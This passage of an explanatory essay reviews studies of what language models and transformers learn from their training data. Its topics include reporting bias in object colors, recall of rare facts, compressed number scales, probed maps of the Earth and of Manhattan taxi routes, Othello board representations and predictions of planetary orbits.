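Color is a convenient test because people can easily say what color things are. For *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021), online workers rated how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colors. The researchers converted the ratings into a distribution of colors for each object. They also counted how often each color word came directly before the object's name in Google's digitized books, and had 14 language models complete sentences such as "Most apples are ...". The table compares the models' answers with the human ratings and the text counts. A correlation of 1 would mean the colors were in the same order in both sets being compared.

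| Objects | Mentions that include a color | Correlation of models with people | Correlation of models with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One typical color (carrot) | 5.6% | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Two to four typical colors (apple) | 9.7% | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Any color (shirt) | 20.3% | 0.43 | 0.63 |

Writers mention color less often when it is predictable, and the models' answers were closer to the text than to the human ratings. Paik and colleagues also conclude that objects with one typical color were the hardest for the models. The evidence for this is weak, because the models' correlations with the human ratings differ by only 0.03 between groups of objects but typically vary by more than 0.2 within a group.

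To find out whether images help, they compared two of the text-only models with CLIP, the image-text model described in the previous section. CLIP cannot complete sentences, so they froze all three models and trained a small network on 311 objects to predict color distributions from the models' representations. On new objects, the correlation between predictions and human ratings was 0.64 for CLIP and 0.55 and 0.54 for the text-only models. Images probably account for part of this gain, but CLIP also learned from different text (captions), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of images.

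Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone limits what a model can understand. A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the color test on much larger text-only models. For objects with one typical color, choosing the color most often written before the object's name is right 43.9% of the time. The best model in the earlier study scored 42.9%. With five solved examples in the prompt, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 82.3% and the largest version of Google's PaLM 80.8%. The smallest GPT-3 scored 19.7%.

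The largest PaLM's answers also correlated more strongly with human ratings (0.66) than with the text counts (0.60), the reverse of the earlier result. So the bias in simple word counts does not limit what a model can learn from text. It is less clear how the large models overcome this bias. Liu and colleagues note that the models may have memorized longer passages that state the typical color, or learned that words like "most" signal the usual case.

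Better average performance may not help with very rare events. Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that earlier models were more accurate than their training text about common but unmentioned actions and properties, but exaggerated very rare ones even more than the text did.

A model may also have learned an obvious fact and fail to apply it. For example, someone who wants to use a car wash has to take the car there, even if it is close enough to walk. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 leading models on everyday tasks with an unstated requirement like this, hidden among numerical details. All the models were prone to miss the requirement, and they failed more often as the researchers added details. Simple changes to the prompt largely fixed the problem, so the models must have already learned the necessary facts.

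### What images add, and what captions omit

Vision models can learn the typical colors of objects without training on text. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, gave five vision models gray pictures of objects and trained linear probes to predict each object's usual color. They tested the probes on kinds of object the probes had not been trained on, so a probe could not succeed by memorizing that bananas are yellow. Always guessing the most common color would be right 14% of the time. For DINOv2, which was trained on images without text, the best probe was right 42% of the time on the smallest version and 48% on the largest, even after they evened out the brightness. The probe may partly rely on texture and material, since things that look alike in gray often have similar colors.

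Text-only models can match vision models on some properties. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025) found that large text-only models ranked close to the best image-text models at predicting the properties people associate with objects.

Pictures help less when their captions leave out the relevant information. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched image captions for words about position, number, time and absence, then checked samples by hand to see whether the words described something visible. They estimate that in LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images used to train open versions of CLIP, 0.1% of captions describe spatial relations, 1.7% give a count, 0.2% describe what comes before or after, and 0.1% mention something absent. For comparison, 3.2% of captions contain the word "black".

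Open models were on average 54 percentage points less accurate than people on tests of these four skills, and larger models or more data did not close the gap. Scale did help a great deal with color. Kamath and colleagues explain that colors are easier to learn because black shoes and a black horse look alike in color, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike. A model that has learned "yellow" from other objects can apply it to bananas, but it can learn much less about "before" from other scenes.

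They also found that asking annotators for the missing information changes the observation process. Annotators whose instructions encouraged detail mentioned positions and counts two to three times as often as those who wrote ordinary captions for the same photographs. Training on captions written to special instructions then improved the models' reasoning.

It is unclear how much training on images improves a model's handling of text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) used a shape-counting task, presented as text or as a picture, to compare language models before and after such training. The image-trained models did much better with the picture, but with text they did about as badly as the originals. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compared matched models trained with and without image content. Their average scores on 15 text benchmarks were nearly the same, although the models trained with images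 did better on commonsense questions.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a larger effect. When the researchers removed a component of the representation associated with image training, the models got worse at spatial questions in text but not at logical ones. These results are compatible, because a model may learn to use a visual representation for a task without getting better at it. The training method also matters. *A failure of Imagination* describes an additional training step that did improve performance on the text version of the counting task.

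### Facts that few documents mention

Some facts are missing from text because they are obvious, but many more are rare because few people write about the subject. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how this affects what models can recall. For each of many thousands of trivia questions, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The count is approximate because only about 60% of the documents they checked by hand contained relevant information.

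BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents in its training data, and over 55% when there were around 10,000. People given the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that those questions were not simply harder.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested the effect directly. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of the questions, which removed about 30% of the training text. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, and both models did badly on questions that had originally had few.

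Larger models recall more rare facts, but accuracy rises only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. Extending this trend, the researchers estimate that a model would need a quadrillion parameters (in their introduction) or more than a quintillion (in their analysis) to match people on rare questions. These figures are roughly 6,000 and 6 million times the size of BLOOM. Neither is a reliable forecast, since both assume that training methods stay the same. But *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes failures on rare knowledge as persistent, even though larger models have improved on average.

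Combining several text collections does not help much either. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five collections. The correlations between the rankings were 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one collection is usually rare in the others.

Giving the model the missing text works better. When the researchers used a keyword search to add three paragraphs from Wikipedia to each prompt, accuracy on rare facts was no longer low. But this works only if somebody has written the fact down where the search can find it.

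### Compressed number scales

Language models can also distort quantities. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that models represent numbers in the correct order, but that the distance between consecutive numbers shrinks as the numbers grow, as on a logarithmic scale, where 10 and 20 are as far apart as 1,000 and 2,000.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) measured how different a model's representations are for each pair of numbers. A logarithmic scale explained 55% to 63% of the variation, while the number of digits explained only 8% to 15%. An earlier study reached the opposite conclusion because its linear probes recovered the numbers themselves better than their logarithms. The 2026 paper argues that the two findings are compatible. A logarithmic curve is almost straight over a short range, so a probe can find a linear scale there even if the scale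 as a whole is compressed.

The way people write numbers adds another distortion. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) asked six models to judge how similar pairs of numbers are. The judgments largely followed a logarithmic scale but also reflected how similar the numbers are as strings of digits. For example, 199 and 200 differ in all three digits even though they are consecutive, while 101 and 901 differ in only one.

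A number's logarithm determines the number exactly, so a compressed scale causes problems only when the representation is imprecise. If a model represents the natural logarithm of a number with an error of 0.05, the number itself will be off by about 5%, which is 0.5 at 10 but 50 at 1,000. That is accurate enough to judge which of two cities is larger, but not to add up an invoice.

### A map of the Earth

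Place names in text come with hints about location, such as the country, the climate and the neighboring towns. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, combines such hints into a map. They trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from a model's representations of the names of 39,585 places around the world. If each row of A is the representation of a place and each row of Y holds its coordinates, the probe is the matrix W that minimizes

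‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where the second term discourages large weights. They made similar datasets for the United States and New York City, and tested each probe on places held back from its training. R² is the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe predicts. Proximity error is the share of places that the probe puts closer to the correct location than the place that belongs there, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The figures are for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters.

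| Places | R² | Proximity error | Proximity error, whole area held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |

An R² of 0.911 still allows large errors in distance. If the longitudes in the dataset had a standard deviation of 70 degrees, the typical error would be about 70 × √(1 − 0.911) ≈ 21 degrees. New York City had the worst fit, as Gurnee and Tegmark expected, because most of its schools, bridges and housing blocks are obscure. The world dataset includes only places whose English Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years, so its good fit applies to fairly well-known places. They acknowledge that this dataset is skewed toward English-speaking countries.

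For the last column, Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe without any places from one country, state or borough, then tested it on those places. This matters because a model might encode only which country a place is in. A probe could then learn where each country lies and produce a good map that the model does not have. Leaving out a country more than doubled the error, but the results were still much better than chance. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence for a real map, since the model could also encode larger regions that cross borders.

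*More than Correlation* (2023) trained probes on two other language models to predict the distances between places as well as their coordinates. These probes also did well on new places, which supports the view that the representations contain some geometry.

These results don't prove that a model uses the map to answer questions. Gurnee and Tegmark searched for individual neurons (single numbers computed inside the network) whose weights lined up with the probe, and found some that tracked location or date. In their clearest test of use, they fixed one "time neuron" at different values, and the smallest model changed its prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book came out. For space, there is stronger evidence that a probe can read a map from the model than that the model uses it. The same distinction arises in the next section, on models trained on taxi routes through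 Manhattan.

Later studies measured geographic skew in models' answers instead of their internal maps. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi's *WorldBench* (2024) asked 20 language models for national statistics such as population and found error rates about 1.5 times as high for sub-Saharan Africa as for North America. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024), Manvi, Khanna and colleagues asked models to rate places around the world. On measurable topics, the ratings had rank correlations of up to 0.89 with the true values, but the models also rated people in poorer places lower on traits such as intelligence and morality. A model can thus locate a place roughly and still misrepresent it, probably in part because of who writes about it.

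### Naming a city from its distances

The strongest evidence that models can recover unwritten facts comes from an experiment that deliberately withheld one. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues took a language model that had already learned about the world's cities and trained it further on documents that contained only distances between known cities and an unnamed city. Afterward, the model could identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without seeing any of the distances in the prompt or first reasoning in writing.

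A few distances are enough to determine a location. Suppose a city is 344 km from London and 878 km from Berlin. Only two points fit, one at Paris and the other in the North Sea off Yorkshire. If the city is also 1,053 km from Madrid, it must be Paris. No single document identifies the city, but the documents together do if the model already knows where London, Berlin and Madrid are. During the additional training, treating the unknown city as Paris would have been an easy way to reduce the error on all the distances at once.

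Models made similar inferences in other tasks. A model trained only on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, and one trained only on pairs of numbers x and f(x) could define f and compute its inverse. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5, but Treutlein and colleagues describe the ability as unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complex structures.

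These results show that models can infer some things nobody has written down, but not that they can undo reporting bias in general. The researchers chose which distances to include without regard to whether a writer would find them interesting, and every distance was direct evidence about the hidden city. On the web, people choose which facts to write down, so a model could combine all the available evidence correctly and still get the wrong answer.

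## A street map learned from taxi routes

A street network is a better test of a learned map than the whole Earth, because researchers can list every intersection and every legal turn. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used Manhattan in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Their data for Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as a line of text with the start, the destination, a list of compass directions such as "N NW NE E", and a mark for arrival. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the next item in these lines, without giving them a map.

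There were three training sets:

- Shortest paths: 2.9 million routes, each the shortest between the pickup and drop-off points of a real taxi ride from early 2014.
- Noisy shortest paths: 31 million routes between the same kinds of points, with random delays added to the streets to imitate traffic.
- Random walks: 91 million routes that start at a random intersection and take random legal turns. The destination is wherever the walk ends.

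For new pairs of start and destination, 96% to 99% of the networks' routes were valid. The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest path 97% of the time.

### Why legal moves are weak evidence

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Players drop discs into a seven-column grid until it is full, and a move is legal unless its column is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the discs.

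Suppose two boards differ only in column 1, which is empty on one board and holds 990 discs on the other, leaving room for ten more. If all other columns are nearly empty, any ten moves are legal on both boards. Only sequences that put at least 11 more discs in column 1 distinguish the boards, so a test of single moves cannot show whether a program can tell them apart. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, establishes that for any two different states, some sequence of moves distinguishes them. It applies to systems that have a finite number of states and in which each move leads to exactly one next state, after states that behave identically are merged. In the taxi data, a state is the current intersection together with the destination.

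### Compression and distinction

Let L_W(q) be the set of move sequences that are legal from state q. Let L_m(s) be the set of sequences that the model accepts after a route s, meaning it gives each of their moves a probability above 1%. The model has recovered the map if L_m(s) = L_W(q) for every state q and every route s that leads to it.

Nobody can check every sequence, so Vafa and colleagues compare pairs of routes. Let s₁ and s₂ be routes that lead to states q₁ and q₂. The true boundary B_W contains the sequences that are legal from q₁ and become illegal from q₂ only at their last move. The model's boundary B_m is defined in the same way, with "accepted after s₁" and "accepted after s₂" in place of "legal". Then

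precision = |B_m ∩ (L_W(q₁) \ L_W(q₂))| / |B_m|,

recall = |B_W ∩ (L_m(s₁) \ L_m(s₂))| / |B_W|,

where the bars count sequences and A \ B means "in A but not in B". Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes.

The compression metric is the precision for two routes that lead to the same state. Any distinction the model makes between them is false, so the score is 1 if it makes none and 0 otherwise. In practice, the researchers generated 30 continuations after one route and checked whether the model also accepted all of them after the other. The distinction metrics are the precision and recall for routes that lead to different states. Both kinds of test are necessary because the random Connect-4 program, which treats all positions alike, would get a perfect compression score but a distinction recall of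 0.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Current intersection read by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three networks seem to have learned the streets when judged by the two older measures (on the left). Only the network trained on random walks comes close on the new measures, and it still fails the compression test for half of the states.

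The compression test is very strict, though. If the continuations average 50 turns, 30 of them contain 1,500 turns, and a single turn below the 1% threshold fails the pair. If such turns occur independently, a rate of about one in 2,200 would be enough to produce a score of 0.50. When Vafa and colleagues lowered the threshold to 1 in 10,000, the random-walk network scored 0.79 on compression and 0.97 on distinction recall. At 1 in a million, compression rose to 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11. They correctly conclude that no threshold gives any of the networks a coherent map, but the random-walk network looks much better at the middle setting than in the published table.

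There is a different reason to be cautious about the two networks trained on shortest paths. The metrics concern legal routes, most of which are not shortest paths. A network that has learned to predict shortest paths should give a pointless loop around the block a very low probability, but that counts as a failure in the recall score. The test routes were also random walks, which look nothing like these networks' training data.

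### Detours and the redrawn map

Detours are a more practical test. While a network generated a route, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced its next turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

| Turns replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
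| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-path routes in the training data average about 38 turns. If each turn has a 1% chance of being replaced, about 68% of these routes will have no replacements, which is almost exactly the share that stayed valid. This suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the shortest-path network fail. When the researchers chose the legal turn that the network ranked lowest as the replacement, the random-walk network's score at a 75% replacement rate fell to 51%.

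They also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Their program keeps the real intersections and adds a real street whenever a route uses one. When a route contains an impossible turn, the program adds an invented street, choosing the one that lets the route continue correctly for longest. It limits the length of streets and the number leaving each intersection. For the random-walk network, the map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets.

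To test whether occasional mistakes by a network with a good map could explain the errors in the map drawn from its routes, the researchers took correct routes and changed one direction in some of them, so that about 20% were faulty, the same share as in the network's routes. The map drawn from these altered routes was much closer to the real one. This rules out isolated mistakes as the explanation, but not every kind of error. Each faulty route in the test had only one wrong direction, whereas a network that has lost track of its position may get many later turns wrong, even if its map is good.

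### Reading and editing an Othello board

Researchers have to examine the network's representation to tell whether it lacks a map or has lost its position on one. Earlier work on the board game Othello had shown how to do this. In Othello, a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on lists of moves without showing it the board or the rules. One version learned from about 112,000 championship games and another from 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves.

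The network trained on synthetic games chose an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. A version whose training games used only three of the four possible opening moves still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time on all kinds of games, so the network had not simply memorized games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the representation. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of the squares, only slightly better than with an untrained network. A probe with an extra layer was wrong about just 1.7%. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to read colors. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the code for a black disc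 changes at every turn. Training linear probes to read "mine", "yours" or "empty" raised accuracy from 75% to 99.6%.

Both groups edited the representation to check whether the network uses it. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to make the network treat one disc as belonging to the other player, then compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.7 to 0.1. Li and colleagues' edits worked even for boards that no legal game can produce.

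The network uses more than the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from the middle of the game onward, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completed the board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. The basic finding has held up in other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

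### A good map and a lost position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, applied similar methods to the original taxi networks and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random walks. They computed a direction for each intersection by averaging that network's representations there and subtracting the overall average. For 99.6% of intersections, these directions identified the current intersection at least 90% of the time.

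To test whether the network uses this position, the researchers waited until a taxi was one turn from its destination, then changed the encoded position to another intersection, also one turn away but in a different direction. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network chose the correct turn for the new position in more than half of the trials. The representation also contains information about the streets. From the state at one intersection, a linear probe predicted where each legal turn leads with 89.2% accuracy, even for intersections left out of the probe's training.

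The network also encodes the direction of the destination, in what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. When they removed it, over 99% of turns remained legal, but the share of distant destinations that the taxi reached fell from 94% to 23%.

They explain the failures by crowding. The network has 1,600 numbers to work with at each layer, but the directions for 4,516 intersections mostly lie in a space of 244 dimensions, so they overlap. If the signal for the true position is weak, interference can make another intersection's signal stronger, and the network may choose a turn that is legal only there. Many such mix-ups do no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. (The inductive bias probe, which the next section covers, had found similar grouping in other sequence models.)

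The signal was weakest on rides unlike those in training. The training rides were random walks, which wander, so half of them started within about nine turns of their destination. In the test used to draw the map, the typical distance was 32 turns. Positions at least 60 turns into a ride with at least 20 still to go made up 0.1% of the positions in familiar rides and 5.4% of those in the map test. In the map test, these positions accounted for 57% of the rides with illegal turns.

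Beckmann and colleagues also dispute what the compression test measures. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, including 94 that failed the test, the network had located both routes at the correct intersection. In another experiment, they kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination. The compression score fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the farthest, although the network still located the routes correctly. The failures therefore came from errors later in the long continuations.

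As a final check, they added the correct position to the representation after every turn:

| | Unedited | With correct position added |
|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Success with 75% of turns replaced by the worst legal turn | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.52 | 0.69 |

This supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the rides with detours still failed. Either the edit is too crude to restore the position fully, or something besides the position goes wrong.

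The two studies are consistent about what the network does. Vafa and colleagues count a model as having recovered the map only if it accepts all legal routes and no others, and the random-walk network fails that standard whatever its representation contains. But the redrawn map is poor evidence about the map inside the network. As on Waterbirds, the representation contained most of the information, but the network used it unreliably in unfamiliar conditions.

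The networks trained on shortest paths are different. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same tests to them:

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where editing the position usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection predicted by a probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
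| Typical error when steering by the goal compass | 26° | 23° | 18° |

These two networks could track direction, but the tests found no reliable map in either. Probing again gave too favorable a picture of the shortest-path network. A separately trained probe could read its position 92% of the time, but editing that position along the probe's directions produced the expected turn in only about a fifth of trials.

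### Different routes or simply more of them

Random walks may teach the map because they cover it better. A shortest path never contains a wrong turn, so shortest-path training data have no examples of what to do after one. In the terms of the first section, those situations have no chance of selection. But the comparison doesn't isolate coverage, because the random-walk set also had 31 times as many routes, and the network trained on it had 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 89 million for the shortest-path network.

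The Othello networks have the same problem. Vafa and colleagues ran their tests on the two versions from Li and colleagues:

| | Championship games | Synthetic games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Valid games, 1% of moves replaced at random | 66% | 99% |
| Valid games, 10% of moves replaced at random | 5% | 97% |

The synthetic set was almost 180 times as large, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of quantity from that of variety either. Vafa and colleagues also say the two networks scored similarly on the older tests, but the original results already showed a large gap. The championship network chose illegal moves 5.17% of the time, about 500 times the synthetic network's rate. The best probe of the championship network was wrong about 9.4% of squares, or six of the board's 64, compared with about one for the synthetic network.

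Later evidence rules out network size and total training as explanations for the taxi results. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a network of just under 90 million parameters on the random walks, going through the data six times instead of once. With three-quarters of the turns replaced at random, it completed 85% of routes, compared with 74% for the much larger original. The noisy-shortest-path network did far worse than the original random-walk network, although according to Beckmann and colleagues the two were the same size. It had also processed more text, 8.4 billion items to 4.7 billion, because it went through its smaller dataset five times.

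Teoh and colleagues also changed the training objective. Besides predicting the next turn, their network learned to predict its own next representation from the current one and the turn taken. This should make it more likely to keep a complete summary of its position instead of looking back through the route. Success with detours rose from 85% to 95%, and the compression score rose from 0.65 to 0.71. But another version, trained to predict several upcoming turns jointly, reached 87% with detours and a compression score of only 0.32, so a better compression score does not always mean a more robust network.

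The remaining differences between the shortest paths and the random walks are the number of different routes, the kind of route, and the starting points, since taxi passengers cluster in busy areas and the random walks start anywhere. To separate the effect of number from that of kind, one could train a network on 2.9 million random walks and compare it with the shortest-path network. The opposite test would need 91 million different shortest paths. That is impossible if each pair of start and destination has only one, because 4,580 intersections form just under 21 million pairs. Using only shortest paths therefore limits both the number and the variety of routes, and collecting more taxi rides would not remove the limit.

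Random walks also leave gaps, as shown by the rides that were long but still far from their destination. Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding such rides to the training data.

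## Planetary orbits predicted without the law of gravity

The taxi networks had to learn thousands of streets one by one, but the motion of a planet follows from one short formula. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

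F = G m M / r²,

where m is the planet's mass, M the sun's mass, r the distance between them and G a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained only to predict positions gets from Kepler to Newton.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems. Each had a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses and up to ten planets, with masses between a ten-millionth and a thousandth of the sun's. Half of the sequences listed the planets' positions every week and half every six months, with a mark at the start to show the interval. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins covering 100 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun) and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next bins.

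The predictions had an R² above 0.9999, but planets move so little between observations that guessing they hadn't moved would already give at least 0.998. Comparing the network with that guess is a better measure of its accuracy. The network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

### The inductive bias probe

Because a linear probe cannot show whether a network will rely on a quantity in a new task, Vafa and colleagues examined how a trained network generalizes from a few examples. Their simplest case, which they call a lattice, is a marker on a line of up to five positions. It starts at position 1 and can move left, move right or stay. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The test has four steps:

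1. Give each state a label of 0 or 1 at random, so that all sequences ending in the same state have the same label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labeled sequences, which means continuing its training on the new task.
3. Record the copy's answers for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies, and compare their answers for pairs of sequences.

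No single answer is correct for a state that did not appear among the 100 examples. But a network that thinks in terms of positions should at least treat sequences ending at the same position alike. The two scores are

R-IB = P(same answer | same state),

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states),

both rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. R-IB measures whether the network respects states, and D-IB whether it distinguishes them. As with the compression and distinction metrics for the taxi networks, a network has to do well on both.

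The researchers ran the test with several kinds of network on the five-position lattice and Othello. The LSTM and Mamba-2 in the table read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary. The untrained transformer learned the labels from a random starting point, without first learning to predict moves.

| | Lattice, R-IB | Lattice, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
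| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

All three trained networks almost always chose legal moves, but none scored high on Othello. The untrained transformer scored higher on it than the trained one.

That last result raises doubts about the scores. When the task was to judge which player had more discs on the board, the trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. Vafa and colleagues write that networks with better scores also did better on new tasks like this one, and report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between accuracy on three such tasks and R-IB / (1 − D-IB). But recalculating the correlations from the paper's tables gives the same values with negative signs, so networks with higher combined scores tended to do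 worse. Much of this comes from one untrained network that distinguished nearly all states but respected few. Dividing the scores may be a bad way to combine them, although the correlation for the disc-counting task stays negative without that network. Either way, the Othello results do not show that a good probe score predicts good performance on new tasks.

### States with the same legal moves

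The scores do help show which states the networks confuse. Two different Othello boards can allow the same next moves, and training a network only to predict moves does little to make it distinguish them. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared D-IB for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. For the transformer, it was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. On the lattice, where the three middle positions all allow the same moves, the figures were 0.63 and 0.71. The other four kinds of network showed the same pattern.

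In another test, they fine-tuned networks to reproduce the whole board. Many of the predicted boards were wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the true board. This is compatible with the earlier finding that linear probes can recover an Othello board almost perfectly from a network. A network can encode the board along with other information, such as the order of the moves, and 100 examples may not be enough to make it rely on the board alone.

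### A different formula for every sample

An orbit's state consists of six numbers: the two masses, two coordinates for the planet's position relative to the star, and two for its relative velocity. The researchers used random weighted sums of these numbers instead of random labels. The fine-tuned networks often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

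They then tested the force directly, in two ways. First, they fine-tuned the network on the eight planets of our own solar system, with the true force given at 1% of the observations. The predicted arrows pointed in the wrong directions and had the wrong lengths. Second, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, on its predictions. They did this for five samples:

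| Sample | Formula fitted to the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + M) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^M)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out the distance. For comparison, the researchers built an "oracle" that received the true state and predicted the force by averaging the known forces at the two most similar states. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

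Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for this. According to the paper's appendix, the samples were random draws from one test set. If the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions, the regression had only one function to find, so five unrelated formulas suggest that it fitted noise. If m is in solar masses, the second formula is practically a constant, because no planet in the data exceeds 0.001 solar masses. The results still show that the predictions did not follow Newton's law closely enough for the program to find it.

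The researchers also gave three leading reasoning models of 2025 a list of 450 positions and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other positions were poor, although the pattern is simple. The force times the squared distance is 0.0212 for both of the known values printed in the paper's sample prompt.

### Neighboring places as unrelated symbols

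Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network received its data. Each of the 7,000 bins has its own token, which starts training as a random list of 768 numbers, so the lists for neighboring bins are initially no more alike than those for bins on opposite sides of the solar system. The network has to learn from the orbits which bins are close together.

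Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the token representations in the network that Vafa and colleagues had released. The probe predicted the coordinates with an R² of about 0.86. If the bins are spread evenly over 100 AU, this corresponds to a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. A circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud with only a roughly correct outline. Liu and colleagues argue that a network that represents positions this poorly cannot work out the distance r, let alone 1/r².

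But the same network predicted positions very accurately, so its later layers must make up for much of the distortion in the first layer. The paper acknowledges that a linear probe on the tokens would miss a map with a curved layout. Such a probe also cannot show what the later layers compute.

To find out what makes a map emerge, they trained small networks on points from one-dimensional sine waves, with V bins and D training tokens. The quality of the map followed

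1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using more than about eight numbers to represent each token did not help further.

The formula correctly predicts the direction of the effect, but not the size of the error in the orbit network. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it predicts a 1 − R² of about one ten-millionth, but the measured value was 0.14. Liu and colleagues fitted the formula to networks with at most 1,024 bins and about 100,000 tokens, and found that the gains slowed markedly in larger runs. At 7,000 bins, more data brought diminishing returns, whereas reducing the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map.

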